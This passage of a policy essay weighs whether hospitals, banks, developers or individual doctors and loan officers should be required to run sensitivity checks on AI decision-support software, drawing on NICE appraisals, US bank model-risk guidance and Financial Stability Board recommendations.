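This looks like a strong influence, but the committee might have made most of the same decisions without the analysis, because the probability rises and falls with a treatment's average value for money. Adalsteinsson and Toumi acknowledge this link but did not test for other explanations. About two-thirds of the appraisals they found gave no probability, so the committee either made little use of it in those cases or left it out of the published account.

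The committee cited uncertainty in all four refusals in the bottom row, but it was worried about the quality of the economic evidence, the model or the way the company had calculated cost-effectiveness. Random draws from a model's inputs don't measure uncertainty about the model itself.

An earlier audit, *Sensitivity analysis in economic evaluation* (Andronis, Barton and Bryan, 2009), provides similar evidence. It reviewed 15 NICE appraisals and found signs that refusal was more common when uncertainty was high. Some committee members said in interviews that high uncertainty should make refusal more likely. But the interviews took place in 2003 and 2004, before NICE published the methods guide that introduced the requirement, so they can't show what the requirement changed. The ranges the committee cited in its decisions came mostly from simple tests with chosen values, even though NICE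 had made probabilistic analysis compulsory.

Hirst, Guy and Murphy (2015), in *SENSITIVITY ANALYSIS*, looked at five appraisals of breast cancer treatments. The simple and probabilistic analyses often gave quite different cost-effectiveness figures, but the differences had no apparent effect on the appraisals' outcomes. Five appraisals are too few to settle the question, and Hirst and colleagues drew no firm conclusion because so many other factors influence the committee.

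None of these studies compares the same decision with and without a sensitivity analysis, so none shows that requiring the analysis changed a decision. A changed decision might not be better, because refusing a treatment merely because of uncertainty can leave patients in worse health.

A brief search found no study of whether the tests that supervisors recommended to banks in 2011 changed the banks' decisions, though a longer search might find one. People who work with the tests disagree about them. KPMG's *From Compliance to Value* (2026) describes sensitivity and stability testing that banks designed just to meet requirements. KPMG sells help with the new guidance, so it has a reason to criticise the old. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, called for the repeal of the 2011 guidance. *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’* reports that senior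 model risk executives at American banks disagreed because they wanted consistent supervision and audit. These executives run the departments that the guidance supported, so they aren't neutral, but they are well placed to know whether the tests find faults.

### A duty on hospitals and banks

A developer can't know how accurately each clinic measures blood pressure, and that accuracy affects how often recommendations change. Local conditions can also stop a good model from working, as poor lighting did with the diabetic eye disease model in Thai clinics. Only somebody at the clinic can find such problems before they affect patients.

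Banks object that uniform rules waste effort on minor models. KPMG says that the old guidance often had validation staff spend time on models that posed no material risk. In October 2025 the OCC acknowledged that, whether or not their risks justified it, even small banks with simple operations had fully validated their models every year or set up their own modelling teams in case a vendor's model failed. PYMNTS's *AI Regulatory Reform Gets Closer Ties to Banking Innovation* (2025) reports that the Bank Policy Institute told the White House science office that the guidance had delayed new or updated AI tools by up to nine months. Nine months is the lobby group's own figure for the longest delay, not the typical one.

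The OCC says that its guidance never required annual validation, but that banks thought it did. A rule that clearly stated which models it covered and how often to test them would have spared small banks much of the validation work.

The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026) raised related objections in a letter about international guidance, warning that inflexible checklists for AI would divert staff from more serious risks. But they wrote that banks already expect AI to be more explainable when it affects credit than when it only helps staff with routine work. If so, requiring sensitivity checks only for credit decisions would cover systems that banks already treat as important and leave out most of the tools the lobby groups want to exempt.

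Their complaint about competition is harder to answer, because lending may move to companies with weaker checks if only banks have to test. A legislator can avoid this by applying the requirement to anyone who makes loan decisions, but a bank supervisor usually has no power over other lenders.

The two groups also argue that banks have little control over the AI they buy. A small bank, for instance, may be unable to make a vendor accept test cases. The groups suggest that regulators separate the duties of developers from those of the organisations that use AI, and cite a Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law requires developers of systems that influence important decisions about people to document known limitations and report material updates to the organisations that use them. Those organisations must notify the people affected, let them correct their data and offer a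 human review.

Sensitivity testing could follow the same division. The developer would run the full set of tests and give the hospital or bank access to do its own testing. The hospital or bank would measure the errors in its inputs and rerun a sample of its cases. A small clinic could send its repeat readings to the developer, which would run the test.

### A duty on doctors and loan officers

The case for requiring a what-if check is the weakest of the three. Letting users edit the inputs could help when they know something the record lacks, such as that a patient had climbed the stairs just before the nurse took the reading. But the small heartbeat study found no measurable gain from letting people do this.

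If a doctor uses the software for 25 patients a day and each required check takes one minute, the checks take 25 minutes a day, mostly for patients whose recommendations would not change under any plausible error. Some doctors would probably start marking the check as done without reading the result.

Requiring users to run sensitivity checks could also shift blame onto them. Suppose a doctor runs the check, sees that the recommendation doesn't change, follows it and harms the patient because the software's threshold was wrong. The record shows that the doctor tested the recommendation, although nobody had told the doctor about the threshold. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for the position of people who take the blame for an automated system they barely control. Defenders of human oversight can reply that somebody has to be responsible for the treatment,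 and that a doctor who ignores a clear warning deserves some of the blame. Blaming the doctor is fair only if the doctor had the time, information and authority to act on the warning.

Most of these problems are avoided if the software runs the check and alerts the doctor only when the recommendation flips. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, recommends a similar approach for AI agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, its final guidance of October 2026 advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. A flip within the plausible range would make a good trigger. Whether doctors respond well to such alerts is a separate question. If too many patients set them off, doctors may learn to dismiss them.

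### Alternatives to a duty

Voluntary guidance is the least burdensome alternative to a requirement. The draft of the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), since finalized, offered financial firms a "menu" of 12 practices, including testing and monitoring in proportion to the risk of each use. It expressly did not set an international standard. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *The FSB’s Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption*, supervisors are likely to draw on the practices anyway, so firms may treat them as more than suggestions.

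The Korean applications suggest that companies are much more likely to run a sensitivity check when it is required. The guidelines at the time required companies to test individual values and assumptions, but only encouraged them to add a probabilistic analysis. Of the 50 applications, 49 included the required tests and 18 included a probabilistic analysis. Probabilistic analysis is also more work, which may explain part of the gap. Companies can also meet a requirement without testing very much, as the arbitrary ranges show.

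Regulators could instead make developers publish their flip rates and let buyers judge them, but a flip rate depends on which patients are tested. Suppose a product's recommendation flips for 40% of patients within two percentage points of the threshold and for nobody else. Its flip rate is 4% if 10% of the test patients are that close to the threshold, and 12% if 30% are. A developer could therefore lower its published rate by testing more patients who are obviously healthy or ill. To prevent this, a disclosure rule would have to require either a common set of test cases or separate rates for patients near to and far from the threshold, which would make it nearly as detailed as a testing rule.

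The two banking groups suggest that oversight of language models may have to rely more on reviewing outcomes and continuous monitoring. Monitoring can find faults that sensitivity tests miss, such as a programming error that raises every patient's predicted risk. But the outcomes for a ten-year risk score take years to observe, and lenders never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Monitoring also rarely shows that a recommendation would have changed under different inputs or assumptions. If an untreated patient has a heart attack, the outcome data don't show that a second blood pressure reading would have led the software to recommend treatment.

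A prospective trial could show whether any of this helps patients. Researchers would randomly assign some doctors to software that warns them of flips and others to the same software without the warning. Heart attacks would be an impractical outcome to measure. Suppose the software warns about 10% of patients, the warning changes treatment for half of them, and each change lowers that patient's risk by one percentage point, a generous assumption for patients so close to a threshold. Across all patients, a heart attack rate of 10% would fall to 9.95%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need more than five million patients in each group. If it enrolled only patients who trigger a warning, it would still need about 55,000 in each.

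A trial of decisions is more realistic. Researchers could record whether doctors repeat doubtful measurements, how long this takes, and how often the final decision matches that of an expert panel with better readings. This would be the right evidence to have before requiring users to run checks. It is less necessary before requiring developers to run them, because a developer can find and fix a fault, such as a weight with the wrong sign, without proof that the fix saves lives.

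### What a workable duty would specify

Whether sensitivity checks are required should depend on the decision the software is used for, not on what the buyer calls it. According to *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, most American banks skipped validation of Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and other generative AI by classing them as productivity tools. A loan officer who asks such an assistant whether to approve an application is using it for decision support, whatever its label. Software that only books appointments or drafts letters can be exempt.

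A duty meant to protect patients and applicants should also rank uses by what a wrong recommendation would do to them, rather than by importance to the institution. Under guidance that the FDIC and the other American bank agencies issued in April 2026, a model deserves closer oversight if it affects a large part of the bank's business or serves an important purpose such as managing financial risk. A model that scores a small range of emergency loans might count as immaterial under that guidance, yet an applicant who is wrongly refused could lose her home.

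A regulator or professional body should publish minimum ranges for common inputs, along with the data behind them, such as repeat blood pressure readings or comparisons of stated earnings with payslips. Developers could test wider ranges freely but would have to give a reason for testing narrower ones. Independence alone won't produce good ranges. In the analyses that Andronis and colleagues audited, independent academic teams often left the basis of their ranges unclear and almost never allowed for inputs that change together. Any duty to run sensitivity checks should therefore require a published justification for every range and joint tests of related inputs.

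In 2011 the Federal Reserve wrote that an effective challenge to a model depends on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch date lacks the right incentives. One who doesn't understand the model will miss its faults, and one whom managers can overrule without explanation has no influence. An outside firm can also have the wrong incentives if the developer chooses it and can easily replace it. For uses with the most serious consequences, the regulator could pick the reviewer from an approved list and charge the developer.

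Before the test, the developer should file its criterion for passing and a plan for what it will do if the system fails, with a deadline for any repair, restriction or withdrawal. Some exceptions are reasonable. Under the 2026 bank guidance, an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. A hospital might need the same freedom in an epidemic, but the exception should expire unless the developer completes the tests.

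American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, another opinion article, argues that validating some AI tools before deployment is nearly impossible because they keep changing afterwards. This is a strong argument against permanent certification but a weaker one against testing, because a developer can still measure how often a specific version changes its recommendation on a stated set of cases, and let the result expire when the version changes.

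Changes other than a new model version also matter. New tools or prompts can change an agent's actions and capabilities, according to the FSB's final report, as described in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A hospital that rewrites the instructions for its language model should therefore rerun the tests even if the vendor has changed nothing. Each retest needs some old cases, to show what the update changed, and some new ones that the developer has never seen.

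A regulator could also introduce the duty in a way that produces evidence of its effects, which NICE's requirement never did. It could apply the rules to a randomly chosen half of the eligible hospitals or lenders in the first year and to the rest in the second. Comparing the two groups in the first year would show whether the tests changed which software the hospitals or lenders used, how staff handled doubtful recommendations and how much the work cost.
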